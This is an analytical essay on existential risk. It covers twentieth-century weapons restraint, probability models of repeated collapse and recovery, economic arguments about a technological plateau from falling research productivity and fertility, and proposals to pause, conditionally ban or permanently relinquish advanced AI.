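Chemical weapons killed roughly 90,000 soldiers in the First World War. The 1925 Geneva Protocol banned their use in war but not their production or storage. Italy used mustard gas in Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936, and Japan used gas in China from 1937. German chemists discovered the nerve agents tabun in 1936 and sarin in 1938. Yet the main European powers, which had large stocks of chemical weapons, did not use them against one another's armies in the Second World War.

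The armies that used gas after the First World War mostly used it on opponents who could not retaliate with gas, as Iraq did against Iran in the 1980s. This suggests that fear of retaliation restrained governments more than memories of the trenches did. A treaty banning possession of chemical weapons came into force only in 1997, and the United States finished destroying its declared stocks in 2023.

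Rivalry spread nuclear weapons much faster. The United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, and the next year it proposed an international authority to control atomic energy. The Soviet Union rejected the plan and tested its own bomb in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. By 1986 the world had about 70,000 warheads.

Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, distinguishes national security from existential security, which concerns the survival of humanity and of advanced civilization. The distinction helps explain the arms race, in which each government could make its own country safer from attack by building more weapons, even as the danger to everyone grew.

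Institutions founded in reaction to nuclear weapons have limited the hazard without removing it. In 1963, President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Most governments instead joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, and only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. The number of warheads has also fallen, to about 12,000.

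The advantage to a rival also depends on the weapon. A contagious disease could kill the people who released it, so it is much less useful than a bomb. Even so, the Soviet Union secretly expanded its biological weapons programme after signing a treaty banning such weapons in 1972.

A recovered civilization might not have the rivals that all these governments had. If one society industrialized centuries before any other, it would have little reason to build a large arsenal. Manheim suggests that a state might even dominate the world for a long time if it developed nuclear weapons early enough. The American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years, but the Soviet Union already had physicists and heavy industry. A power surrounded by farming villages could keep its lead much longer, unless it broke up into rival states.

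### Why the victors are a weak guide

The countries that led these arms races had won their wars. They still had working governments, factories and laboratories, so they could continue existing weapons programmes or quickly start new ones. Survivors of a global collapse would have to recreate the whole industry first, which would take much longer and give them more opportunities to decide against it.

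The victors had also suffered much less from the new weapons than their enemies had. Nobody has ever used a nuclear bomb against a country that had its own. Japan, the only country attacked with nuclear weapons in war, has never built them, though it has been able to for decades. American protection makes that restraint easier, so Japan does not clearly show what victims would do if they had to defend themselves. But everyone who survived a global collapse would be a victim, and they might be far more afraid of what caused it than Americans were of nuclear weapons in 1945.

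Other differences suggest that survivors would be less cautious. They would have no functioning world in which to set up inspections and treaties. The people who regained the ability to build the weapons might live 500 years after the disaster, whereas the governments that built nuclear weapons in the 1950s were full of people who remembered Hiroshima. The twentieth century is therefore good evidence that fear alone does not stop rivals who already have a weapons industry, but much weaker evidence about people who would have to build one from nothing.

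### What people would remember

If rivalry were strong enough, the argument that a recovered civilization would rebuild the hazards could hold without assuming that people had forgotten the disaster. According to *Nuclear One-Worldisms, Planetary Vulnerability and Whole Earth Security* (Deudney, 2024), nuclear weapons have been central to world politics and to thinking about humanity's prospects since they appeared. Governments still built tens of thousands of them during that time.

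Memory could still make a recovered civilization more careful. Arepo notes that its people would have at least one cataclysm to learn from. But according to OscarD's *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill thinks the lesson would have only a small effect. OscarD agrees, and adds that a disaster might instead leave countries more suspicious of one another and readier to fight. People who remembered the war could then conclude that they had needed more weapons.

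Records could also bring the danger back sooner, because a physics textbook that covers the harm radiation does also explains fission. If the survivors lost all such books, their descendants would take longer to rediscover nuclear weapons but would have no warning from the past. Keeping histories of the disaster and no technical manuals would avoid both problems, but nobody can ensure that only the histories survive.

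The effect of a collapse on institutions is just as uncertain. MacAskill expects the culture that follows a catastrophe to be less cooperative and less trusting. OscarD thinks democracies might survive a nuclear winter unusually well, because the least affected regions would probably include Australia, New Zealand and southern South America. His list is tentative, since he based it partly on answers from AI systems. If it is right, the people best placed to rebuild would have few warheads or weapons designers nearby, because none of those countries has a nuclear arsenal.

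### What would be left to use

A hazard might survive the collapse, so a civilization might not need to rebuild it. Arepo considers a shock that destroys much modern technology but leaves the nuclear arsenals and a decent fraction of industry intact or quickly recoverable. People would then be back in danger almost immediately, perhaps without working governments, reliable communications or inspectors. The hotline between Washington and Moscow would be of little use to a local commander who had taken over a missile base.

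| Hazard | What people need to build it | What survivors might inherit | When it could return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Fissile material and large plants to produce it | Warheads for some decades, and fissile material for thousands of years | At once if weapons survive, otherwise after heavy industry |
| Engineered pathogens | A modest laboratory, trained biologists and reliable supplies | Books, equipment and perhaps samples | Possibly before heavy industry |
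| Advanced AI | Chip factories and a great deal of electricity | Papers for centuries, and chips and model files for perhaps a few decades | Soon after the collapse on old machines, otherwise very late |

Nuclear warheads would gradually become less reliable, since many contain tritium, a form of hydrogen with a half-life of about 12 years. But the main form of plutonium in them has a half-life of about 24,000 years. Producing fissile material such as plutonium is the hardest part of making a bomb, and survivors who found old warheads would already have it.

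Most frozen samples of dangerous microbes would spoil after the power failed, but some bacteria are tougher. British scientists tested anthrax on the Scottish island of Gruinard in 1942, and the soil was still dangerous four decades later. Anthrax hardly ever spreads from person to person, so it is a poor example of a germ that could end civilization. If a recovered society did face such a germ, it would more likely be because somebody had relearned biology than because an old sample had survived.

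Advanced AI would be the hardest hazard to rebuild, because only a handful of factories make the best chips, and they depend on suppliers around the world. A trained model would be easier to preserve for a while. One with a trillion parameters (the numbers that determine how it works) would fit on a two-terabyte hard drive at two bytes per parameter. But few drives last more than a few decades, and a printed copy would fill around a billion pages. Papers describing how to train such a model could last for centuries, though they would be useless until someone could build the chips. This hazard might therefore disappear for a very long time even if the knowledge survived.

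### Models of repeated danger

Bostrom calls a global collapse that people recover from "a giant massacre for man, a small misstep for mankind". On the EA Forum, Arepo uses models to test whether the misstep would be small. Arepo defines a *milestone catastrophe* as one that throws civilization back past a stage of development that it must go through again, for example by destroying all industry. Even if people always recovered, each return to the dangerous stage would expose them to its risks again.

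The simplest model has seven states. Civilization can be extinct, preindustrial, industrial, in its current "time of perils", in a future time of perils, settled on several planets, or interstellar. Extinction and the interstellar state are the two possible endings. The phrase "time of perils" comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. Arepo dates the current one from 1945 and defines it as a period when people have technology that could destroy civilization but do not yet have isolated settlements that could carry on without the rest of civilization.

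The user chooses the probability of moving from each state to the others. These probabilities depend only on the present state, not on earlier ones. The model then calculates the probability that civilization will become interstellar before it goes extinct. Becoming interstellar is a narrower goal than Bostrom's posthuman condition, which people could reach without leaving Earth.

Arepo separates the current time of perils from later ones because their odds might differ. We have survived the Cuban Missile Crisis and other close calls, whereas a recovered civilization would have to get through its own equivalents to reach our present level. It would also lack our fossil fuels. But it would have a past disaster to learn from and the remains of our technology to study.

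In an example based on an early estimate, the follow-up post, *Two tools for rethinking existential risk*, puts the chance of becoming interstellar at 52 per cent from the present day, 28 per cent from a future time of perils and 23 per cent from a preindustrial state. In the model, a preindustrial civilization can become interstellar only by passing through a time of perils. Dividing 23 by 28 therefore implies about a four-in-five chance that it would reach a time of perils.

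If recovery restored the 52 per cent chance we have now, people in a preindustrial state would have a chance of about 43 per cent. Most of the drop from 52 to 23 per cent therefore comes from worse odds after recovery, and only about nine percentage points come from the possibility that industry never returns. Estimates of recovery alone, such as Rodriguez's, leave out the larger loss from those worse odds. The numbers are guesses, as the post states, and other people who tried the calculator got very different results.

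A fuller version of the calculator counts the catastrophes a civilization has been through and lets the odds change with each one. It also includes smaller setbacks, such as a pandemic that costs two years of progress, because these keep people in danger for longer. This version requires about 65 parameters, and nobody has good evidence for most of them.

### A worked example

In a simpler example with invented numbers, each passage through the dangerous stage has a 50 per cent chance of ending safely, a 40 per cent chance of ending in collapse and a 10 per cent chance of ending in extinction. People recover from 90 per cent of collapses and then face the same odds again.

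The chance of collapse followed by recovery is 0.4 × 0.9, or 0.36. If *S* is the chance of eventually succeeding, then *S* = 0.5 + 0.36*S*, which gives *S* = 0.5/(1 − 0.36), or about 78 per cent. The other 22 per cent is the chance of extinction during a dangerous passage (about 16 per cent) or collapse without recovery (about 6 per cent). The chance of collapsing and recovering ten times in a row is about 1 in 27,000.

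Every later passage might be harder, with a 30 per cent chance of safety, a 50 per cent chance of collapse and a 20 per cent chance of extinction. After one recovery, a civilization's chance of eventually reaching safety would then be 0.3/(1 − 0.45), or about 55 per cent. Before the first passage, it would be 0.5 + 0.36 × 0.55, or about 70 per cent.

The drop from 78 to 70 per cent is modest because half of all civilizations succeed the first time and never face the harder odds. The drop is much larger for those that collapse. If later passages are no harder, a collapse reduces the chance of eventual success from 78 to 70 per cent, a tenth of the loss from extinction. If they are harder, it reduces the chance from 70 to 49 per cent, almost a third of the loss from extinction. Learning from the disaster could instead make later passages safer. If they had a 70 per cent chance of safety, a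 20 per cent chance of collapse and a 10 per cent chance of extinction, the initial chance of eventual success would rise to about 81 per cent.

These calculations assume that we know the odds. Suppose instead that we don't know whether the dangerous stage is easy or hard, and consider the two equally likely. If it is easy, the chances of safety, collapse and extinction are 80, 10 and 10 per cent. If it is hard, they are 20, 70 and 10 per cent. The averages are the same as in the first example, but the chance of eventual success is now 71 per cent, down from 78. Most collapses happen if the stage is hard, so a collapse would be evidence that the odds had been bad all along, and a civilization that had collapsed once would have only a 27.5 per cent chance of getting through safely on its next attempt.

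### Whether scarcity makes each attempt harder

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* (Arepo, 2025) gives a reason to expect that each collapse makes another more likely. Every civilization uses up the resources that are easiest to reach, so the next one develops more slowly and remains in danger for longer. If the annual risk of collapse is *r* and the dangerous period lasts *N* years, the chance of getting through it without collapsing is (1 − *r*)^*N*. Each collapse multiplies the length of the period by a factor that Arepo calls friction.

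In one of Arepo's middle cases, the annual risk is 0.3 per cent and the first dangerous period lasts 155 years. We have survived 80 of those years, so we have an 80 per cent chance of surviving the other 75. The next civilization would have to survive all 155, so its chance would be 63 per cent even with no extra scarcity. If scarcity made its dangerous period four times as long, the chance would fall to 16 per cent.

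A civilization that recovered from each collapse could always try again, so it would never strictly lose its potential. But Arepo argues that after several collapses, its chance of success might be close to zero. On this view, a series of recoverable disasters could do nearly as much harm as an existential catastrophe.

The size of the effect depends on friction, which Arepo says is extremely hard to estimate even roughly. One objection is that our ruins would supply later civilizations with ready-made materials. Arepo replies that most of this advantage would disappear if recovery took more than a few centuries, because much of the metal would corrode and scatter within perhaps 500 years. Dartnell's corroded skyscraper may be an exception, because a large building could leave a useful deposit of rust even after thinly spread metal was lost.

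A more serious difficulty is that Arepo keeps the annual risk constant when development slows down. That makes sense for a danger that exists every year, such as the accidental launch of existing weapons. It makes less sense if the danger comes mainly from inventing new weapons, because a civilization that developed at a quarter of the speed would also invent weapons at a quarter of the speed. If its annual risk were a quarter as high, the longer period would make almost no difference, and its chance would still be about 63 per cent.

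## How progress could level off without anyone choosing it

A civilization might avoid collapse but never become posthuman because its technology stopped improving. This could happen even if everybody wanted progress to continue, so it differs from a deliberate refusal to develop a technology.

Technology could level off close to where it is today, or rise for centuries and then stop below the posthuman condition. It could also stop at technological maturity, when little is left to invent. Only the first two are plateaus in Bostrom's sense. Growth cannot go on forever. An economy that grew by 2 per cent a year would be about 10^86 times larger after 10,000 years, and the observable universe contains only about 10^80 atoms. But growth could end far above the posthuman boundary, so its end would not necessarily be a plateau in Bostrom's sense.

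### Stopping near today's level

Bostrom calls the first possibility the static view and finds it implausible. It would mean that humanity has just arrived at its final condition, during what the historian Vaclav Smil calls "the most rapid and the most profound change" in recorded history. It would also break several long trends. Bostrom calculated that if the world economy kept growing as it had in the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost 50 times richer by 2100.

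He also lists technologies that already look feasible, such as treatments for ageing, drugs that adjust personality and mood, and sensors that track what goes on inside people's bodies. He asks anyone who doubts that these will arrive whether they would still doubt it over 200 years, or 10,000, since many doubts turn out to be about timing.

The list is better evidence than the trend, since growth can slow for reasons that his calculation leaves out. The static line as drawn is already wrong, because technology has advanced since 2007. A defender could raise the line to today's level, but would then have to explain why progress would stop now when it didn't in 2007.

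### Physical limits and sheer difficulty

The other plateau line levels off well above the present, so something would have to stop progress there. Bostrom doubts that physics would, because he sees no fundamental obstacle to building the technology for a posthuman condition. Of his criteria for that condition, a lifespan of more than 500 years is the easiest to check. One ocean quahog, a clam collected off Iceland, had lived for 507 years. A clam is much simpler than a person, but its age suggests that no law of physics stops living tissue from lasting that long.

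A posthuman condition might be possible but too hard to reach. Bostrom replies that this depends on the kind of difficulty. If reaching it takes many hard but feasible steps, he argues, people will eventually complete them all. The difficulty would then cause a delay, and he says he is not much concerned with timescales at this point.

Timescales matter a good deal if the steps keep getting harder. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first step takes ten years and each later one takes 10 per cent longer than the last. A civilization would complete only 72 steps in 100,000 years. If becoming posthuman required 100 steps, it would take about 1.4 million years. Although every step would be feasible, the civilization would have spent the whole 100,000 years on a plateau.

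### Complexity that defeats trial and error

Bostrom thinks difficulty could stop progress altogether only if every route to a posthuman condition ran through enormously complex systems that tolerate no errors. People could not build such a system by trial and error, or by testing each part before putting the parts together, as engineers do when they run a jet engine on a test stand before anyone flies with it.

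Some writers have suggested that technology is heading towards such barriers. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Charles Perrow argued that attempts to make complex systems safer often backfire, because each safety device adds complexity and with it new ways for parts to interact unexpectedly. Extra guards at a weapons site, for example, give attackers more people to recruit. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued in 2000 that software development had run into a complexity barrier.

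Bostrom calls these arguments problematic without explaining why. Perrow's argument shows that complex systems will have accidents, not that people cannot build them. Airliners have become both more complex and much safer since the 1950s. Lanier's argument applies best to software that programmers write line by line, but developers now produce AI systems largely by training them, which is a kind of automated trial and error.

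Bostrom's main reply is that a plateau would require barriers in biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI, because any one of them could lead to a posthuman condition. He finds it unlikely that all three would be blocked.

The reply is convincing if the barriers are independent. Suppose, again with invented figures, that each of three routes has a 70 per cent chance of being impassable. If the barriers are independent, the chance that all three routes are impassable is about 34 per cent, but if a single cause could close all three, the chance is 70 per cent. Bostrom considers one such cause, a limit on how complex a society can become, similar to the burden that Tainter blamed for past collapses. He points out that this limit would have to cause stagnation instead of collapse, and that posthuman technology may not require a more complex society than ours.

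Economists have since described two other causes that would slow every field together. Ideas may become harder to find, and there may be fewer people to look for them. Bostrom comes close to the first in his discussion of the singularity hypothesis. He notes that people make the easiest improvements first, but does not ask whether this could produce a plateau.

### Ideas that get harder to find

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much research it takes to keep progress steady. Their best-known example is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. By the 2010s, keeping up that pace took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The economists also found that research productivity was falling in farming and medicine.

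These results depend on measuring progress in percentages. The first doublings of Moore's law added a few thousand transistors to a chip, whereas recent ones have added billions, so the number of transistors added per researcher has risen greatly. Percentages may not be the right measure for judging whether progress will plateau, because the posthuman thresholds are fixed levels, which a civilization could cross even if its growth rate kept falling.

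Progress could level off mainly because the number of researchers can't keep growing as it has. Rich countries expanded research partly by educating more people and by moving a larger share of workers into it, and that share cannot rise above 100 per cent. For Our Posterity's *My Favorite Chad Jones Papers* reproduces an estimate that such temporary changes account for 1.7 percentage points of the American economy's 2 per cent annual growth since the 1950s. There is still unused talent, particularly in China and India and among women whom earlier barriers kept out of invention, and employing it would give growth a large but one-time boost.

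### Growth with a shrinking population

After those gains run out, the number of researchers depends on the number of people. Jones (2022), in *The End of Economic Growth?*, worked out what happens if that number falls. In a simple version of his model, everybody has some chance of coming up with a useful idea, and knowledge grows at the rate

*g* = α*N*/*A*^β

where *N* is the number of people, *A* is the stock of knowledge and α is a constant. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is zero, they don't get harder, and a constant population produces constant growth. Jones takes a value of about 3 from the work with Bloom. A world that knew twice as much as ours would then need eight times as many people to grow at the same rate.

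Jones then lets the population shrink by a fixed percentage each year. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, the total number of years people will live from now on is only about 100 times the number they live this year. This limits how much knowledge they can produce, so income per person rises towards a ceiling. Jones calls this the Empty Planet result.

The ceiling is surprisingly low. Income that initially grows by 1 per cent a year ends up 170 per cent above today's level if β is zero, but only about 60 per cent above it if β is 3. In another version, where β is 2 and doubling the population less than doubles the flow of ideas, income rises by about 90 per cent. Jones says knowledge would get halfway to its ceiling in 85 to 133 years in these last two cases. Those times fit a population that shrinks by half a per cent a year. If it shrinks by 1 per cent a year, his formula gives about 49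 to 73 years.

He also finds that a society can wait too long to change course. In his main example, a society returns to lasting growth in both population and income if it switches early enough to the policy that maximizes people's welfare in the model. Once productivity growth has fallen below about 0.1 per cent a year, even that policy leads to the Empty Planet, because another child adds so little useful knowledge. Parents could still choose to have larger families, so the Empty Planet is not inevitable even then.

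### Fertility and population projections

World fertility fell from 2.6 births per woman in 2007 to 2.2 in 2025, according to *Falling fertility rates threaten long-term energy demand* (2026), by the energy consultancy Wood Mackenzie. A rich country needs about 2.1 births per woman to replace its population, and countries where many children die need more. In *Terra Incognita* (2026), Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick conclude that humanity is probably already below replacement. They separated a common worldwide trend from the trends specific to each of 236 countries, and found that 219 of the country-specific trends point downwards and none has levelled off.

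Forecasters disagree about when the population will peak. The United Nations (2024) expected a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and a slight fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. Aris (2026), in *Global fertility rates fall below the replacement rate for the first time*, reports that Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick put the peak at about 9 billion around 2056. The United Nations' low-fertility scenario, which Wood Mackenzie cites, has 8.9 billion people in 2053 and 7.0 billion in 2100.

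Yearly births can fall just because women are having children later. Geruso and Spears (2026), in *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility*, therefore look at how many children each generation of women has over a lifetime. Where that number has fallen low, it has not recovered. They conclude that low fertility is likely to persist, and that policies to encourage births can raise the annual figures without much changing the lifetime total. Singapore, for instance, has committed close to S$7 billion to marriage and parenthood incentives in its 2026 financial year. Aris reports that its fertility rate fell to a record low of 0.87 in 2025.

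If world fertility settled at 1.5 and generations were 30 years apart, the population would eventually shrink by about 1.1 per cent a year, close to the rate in Jones's example. But the evidence that low fertility will persist covers only a few generations, and the years to 2100 are less than a thousandth of Bostrom's 100,000. That evidence supports a forecast of slower growth over the next century or two much better than a forecast for the rest of the period.

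In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), William MacAskill combines the two mechanisms to argue that progress could stall for a long time. Progress needs ever more researchers, but the population that supplies them will stop growing, and AI may not arrive in time to replace them. His main worry is that a stalled civilization would keep its dangerous weapons without ever inventing better protection against them. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will tire and fall if she stays where she is. If he is right, stagnation is more alarming but a permanent plateau is less likely, because a stalled civilization could eventually collapse or die out.

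### What could restart growth

Jones himself mentions that groups with high fertility could reverse the decline. His example is the ultra-Orthodox community in Israel, where women have had more than seven children on average in recent decades. If such a group made up one person in a thousand and grew by 2 per cent a year while everyone else declined by 1 per cent, it would be half of humanity after about 230 years. The world's population would then be about 1.6 billion and already growing again.

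However, the group's fertility may fall, or many of its children may leave. With generations of 30 years, the group would stop growing if about 45 per cent of each generation left and adopted the habits of the majority. Fernandez-Villaverde and Norrick expect even very religious societies to sustain a fertility rate of only about 1.8 children per woman, which is below replacement. The group might also have little interest in science, in which case the population could recover without a recovery in research.

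This reply is strong for the next two centuries but much weaker for the next thousand. A decline lasts only if every group keeps its fertility low. As with the technical barriers, one exception is enough to end it, and an exception could arise in any of many generations. A few of the groups with higher fertility might value science, or come to value it.

AI could also do the work of the missing researchers. Jones allows that it might improve the production of ideas enough for living standards to keep rising while the population falls, and factories can produce computers faster than children can grow up to be scientists. One objection is that AI researchers would face the same shortage of easy ideas. With β at 3, the effective research workforce must grow by 3 per cent a year to keep knowledge growing by 1 per cent, whether it consists of people or machines. A second objection is that a shrinking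 economy might stop developing AI before it was good enough to help. Timing matters most here, so evidence on how much AI already speeds up research is relevant.

Neither objection is a reason to think AI would fail permanently. A civilization that stalled just short of useful AI researchers would need only a little more progress to get them, and it would keep whatever it had already built.

### A permanent plateau or a delay

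The Empty Planet cannot be a lasting plateau. Shrinking by 1 per cent a year, a population of 8 billion would fall to a single person in about 2,300 years. The decline would either end in extinction or stop, after which the population would settle at some level or start to grow again.

In Jones's model, a population that settles at a constant size, however small, never stops making discoveries. Its living standards rise without limit, though more and more slowly. If knowledge now grows by 1 per cent a year and β is 3, such a population doubles its knowledge after about 230 years. The next doubling takes nearly 1,900 years and the one after that about 15,000. After 100,000 years, knowledge is about 14 times today's level, or 45 times if β is 2.

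Whether that is enough to reach posthumanity depends on how much more knowledge is required. A treatment that stopped ageing might be only one or two doublings of knowledge away, and Bostrom's rule requires only one such achievement. If every criterion required a hundredfold increase in knowledge, humanity would remain in the human condition for the whole 100,000 years.

Progress reaches a real ceiling only if people also lose knowledge. Jones notes that if they lost a fixed share each year, a shrinking population would get poorer. If the population stayed constant instead, the same rate of loss would stop economic growth once new ideas only replaced forgotten ones. If discoveries now add 1 per cent a year to knowledge and people forget 0.1 per cent, knowledge levels off at a little more than twice its present level.

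Steady forgetting is the best case for a permanent plateau that nobody chooses, because it blocks every route to further progress and needs no disaster. Tasmania is a partial precedent. The economist Michael Kremer, whom Jones cites, noted that its stock of technology declined over thousands of years. But Tasmania had a small, isolated population without writing, and Kremer thought such losses mattered little for the world as a whole. For a society with printing and computers to plateau this way, it would have to keep forgetting at a steady rate without ever improving its records. Its population would also have to stay about the same size, since a larger one would raise the level at which progress stops.

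Falling research productivity and falling population therefore explain a delay better than they explain a permanent plateau. Unlike complexity barriers, they meet Bostrom's requirement for something that slows every route at once, but neither prevents people from starting again. The delay could still outlast Bostrom's horizon if it were as long as the one before farming began.

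## Giving up advanced AI permanently and worldwide

Humanity could also stop short of the posthuman boundary on purpose. Relinquishment is a decision not to develop a technology, and Bostrom points out that it can explain a plateau only if it is global and permanent. If one country kept developing advanced AI, or if everyone stopped for 500 years and then started again, technology could still advance past the boundary.

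Most proposals to stop AI are weaker than *permanent relinquishment*, which has no end date and no condition for lifting it. A *pause* stops work for a limited time. A *conditional ban* lasts until the world meets some requirement, such as good evidence that the technology is safe. A ban on one class of system, such as weapons that choose their own targets, lets the rest of the field advance. These labels describe what people intend, and the result may differ. Governments could renew a pause indefinitely or repeal a permanent ban after thirty years.

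### Bill Joy and his critics

Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, brought the idea to a wide public. He expanded a short talk from October 1999, *Technology and Humanity Reach Crossroads*, into an essay for Wired (2000). He feared genetic engineering, nanotechnology (building things molecule by molecule) and robotics, in which he included intelligent machines, because their products might copy themselves and spread out of control. He thought the knowledge behind them would spread too, since ideas can be copied freely, while nuclear weapons need uranium that has to be mined and refined.

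Joy also considered settling space and building defensive shields. He thought that settling space quickly would leave most people on Earth, and that the settlers might take the same dangers with them. Shields might be as dangerous as the threats. Eric Drexler had proposed a kind of immune system of tiny machines to protect the living world from runaway nanotechnology, but Joy objected that it might attack the living world itself. He concluded that the only realistic choice was to limit the most dangerous technologies "by limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". He set no time limit, and his remark that some knowledge is "best forgone" suggests that he meant the limits to last.

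The inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose ideas had helped to alarm Joy, wrote one of the main replies. *Promise and Peril* (Kurzweil, 2000) argued that these technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. In Communications of the ACM, Kurzweil added that nanotechnology is the end result of a trend towards smaller parts across all technology, and that so many separate projects contribute to it that there is no central programme to cancel. He warned that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave the expertise with the least responsible people. He did accept relinquishment "at the right level", meaning narrow limits on particularly dangerous designs.

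The philosopher Max More was harsher in Extropy Institute's *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000). He thought global relinquishment had practically no chance of success because six billion people would not all agree to give up technologies with such large medical, material and military benefits. He argued that partial relinquishment would be worse than none because it would disarm only responsible people. He preferred built-in safeguards, such as tiny machines that stop working without some rare ingredient.

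The argument that a ban would drive work underground depends on how much equipment the work needs. A small hidden group might alter a microbe, but it could not secretly build a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city. For now, the argument is therefore weaker against a ban on the largest AI systems than against Joy's wider proposal, though it would get stronger if training needed much less equipment.

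The computer scientist Michael Dertouzos doubted that anyone could choose the right technologies to give up. In excerpts published by the Foresight Institute as *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asks whether cars have been good or bad for society on balance. If we cannot answer that about an old invention, he argues, we can hardly judge new ones in advance. This is a good objection to an irrevocable ban but a poor one to a pause, since people who cannot foresee a technology's consequences have some reason to go slowly.

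John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid thought both enthusiasts and pessimists ignored the influence of society. In *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, they recall that futurists of the 1950s predicted a small nuclear power plant in every home. In a longer version, *Don't Count Society Out* (2001), they blame a kind of tunnel vision for making one technological future seem unavoidable. If they are right, Joy may have exaggerated the danger, but Kurzweil was also too quick to call the technologies inevitable.

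### What recent proposals ask for

In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published a *Statement on Superintelligence*. Superintelligence means AI that greatly outperforms people at almost every mental task. The signatories call for a prohibition on developing it until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be developed safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

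Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go further in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, they want nations to ban advanced AI, the computing infrastructure that supports it and research into better algorithms. Their treaty would have no end date, but Bostrom thinks they favour building superintelligence eventually, after a presumably very long delay. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both work, published a draft agreement in November 2025. Its title refers to preventing the "premature" creation of superintelligence, which implies a later date might be acceptable.

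Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, asked for much less in September 2026. He wanted to slow the leading developers enough to gain a year or two. Bostrom's rough suggestion is to move quickly until very capable AI exists, then perhaps pause briefly before deploying it fully, because researchers can learn most about safety by studying the actual system.

| Proposal | What would stop | For how long | What would end it |
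|---|---|---|---|
| Joy | The most dangerous work in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics | No limit given | No condition given |
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Development of superintelligence | Until both conditions hold | Scientific consensus on safety, and public support |
| Yudkowsky and Soares | Advanced AI, its infrastructure and research into better algorithms | Unlimited | No fixed date, though they seem to expect an end |
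| Amodei | Nothing outright, but progress would slow | An extra year or two | The end of that period |
| Bostrom | Full deployment of a system that already exists | Often months or a few years | Too little further gain in safety to justify waiting |

None of the recent proposals would make humanity give up advanced AI forever. Joy came closest, but he was vague about it. A conditional ban could still last forever if nobody met the condition. Scientists may find it very hard to agree that something is safe before anyone has built it, and opponents could always ask for more evidence.

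Bostrom worries that a pause in AI development could become permanent, and he thinks the risk depends on who imposes it. If one company uses its lead over its rivals to take extra precautions, the pause ends when a rival catches up. A government moratorium could last longer, especially if it came from a political movement that made the idea of superintelligence shameful. A tightly enforced international ban is the most likely to become permanent, because development could not continue elsewhere.

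### Other routes past the boundary

Even a perfect ban on AI would not be enough to create a plateau. Meeting any one of Bostrom's criteria would make the world posthuman, and several could be met without AI. For example, biologists without advanced AI might need centuries to find a treatment that stopped ageing, but they could still find one while the ban was in force.

A ban on AI might even encourage other kinds of enhancement. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest creating a team of genetically engineered geniuses to help humanity make the transition to superintelligence safely. One team would not make the world posthuman, because Bostrom's cognitive criterion applies to a large fraction of the population, but if parents everywhere could use the same methods, their descendants might meet it.

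To keep humanity on a plateau, governments would therefore also have to limit life extension, cognitive enhancement, the size of settlements in space and treatments for psychological suffering. Some of these limits, such as denying patients a safe cure for despair, would be much harder to defend than a ban on AI, which governments can justify by saying that superintelligence might kill everyone.

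Joy's package covers more of these routes than the recent proposals do. He also argued that people should not pursue near immortality without considering the added risk of extinction. But he wanted to avoid disasters, so he would not obviously have included a safe treatment for ageing. Giving up every route to a posthuman condition is a much larger demand than any of these proposals makes.

### How enough people would come to want it

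Bostrom asks how unwillingness could grow strong enough to stop what looks like an inexorable process of research and invention. Kurzweil, in MIT Technology Review's *Kurzweil vs. Dertouzos*, calls giving up technological advancement "economic suicide" for individuals, companies and nations. That is a strong argument against stopping alone, but a weaker one against everyone stopping together, since no country would then fall behind its rivals. Each country would still gain by cheating, so the agreement would have to make cheating difficult as well as unpopular.

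People would also disagree about whether to stop, partly because some would lose more than others by stopping. Bostrom argues that people who are old, ill or poor should generally want superintelligence sooner, if it would bring cures and wealth, whereas young, healthy and comfortable people have less to lose by waiting. Under a permanent ban, this disagreement would recur in every generation, because some people would always be dying of something that AI might cure.

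A ban could last forever even if nobody firmly decided that it should. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always decides to wait a little longer. Governments might likewise postpone superintelligence each time the agreed date arrived. This could happen even if everyone acted consistently. If the people in charge were always healthy and not very old, each group might sensibly prefer to wait a few decades, and their successors would then make the same choice.

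Bostrom expects competition to prevent endless postponement in most cases, but he is more concerned about a world in which one country or international body controls the timing. Enough unwillingness to block advanced AI therefore seems less improbable than it did in his earlier paper. A ban might begin after a frightening accident and continue because no one in power wanted to be responsible for ending it.

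### Enforcing it everywhere

A permanent ban must leave no country or underground movement able to continue the research. According to Joy's *Wired* essay, relinquishment is harder to verify when forbidden activities look like permitted ones. He thought nuclear technology was comparatively easy to monitor, because its civilian and military uses were reasonably separate and inspectors could measure radioactivity. AI is harder to monitor because the same chips can train a forbidden system or run a permitted translation service.

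In another respect, a ban on advanced AI is easier to enforce, because the largest systems need equipment that is difficult to hide. Only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and inspectors there could register each chip and record who bought it. A cluster of 100,000 such chips uses well over 100 megawatts, so its power lines and cooling equipment would be visible. Inspectors could visit the data centres to check what the chips were doing. Bostrom mentions a simple version in which the United States and China suspend large training runs and let inspectors confirm that their biggest centres are idle.

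MIRI's draft agreement shows how low the limits might have to be. It would prohibit training runs of more than 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the usual estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. It would also require monitoring of any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a type of AI chip introduced in 2022. Even at their theoretical maximum speed, 16 of these chips would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations.

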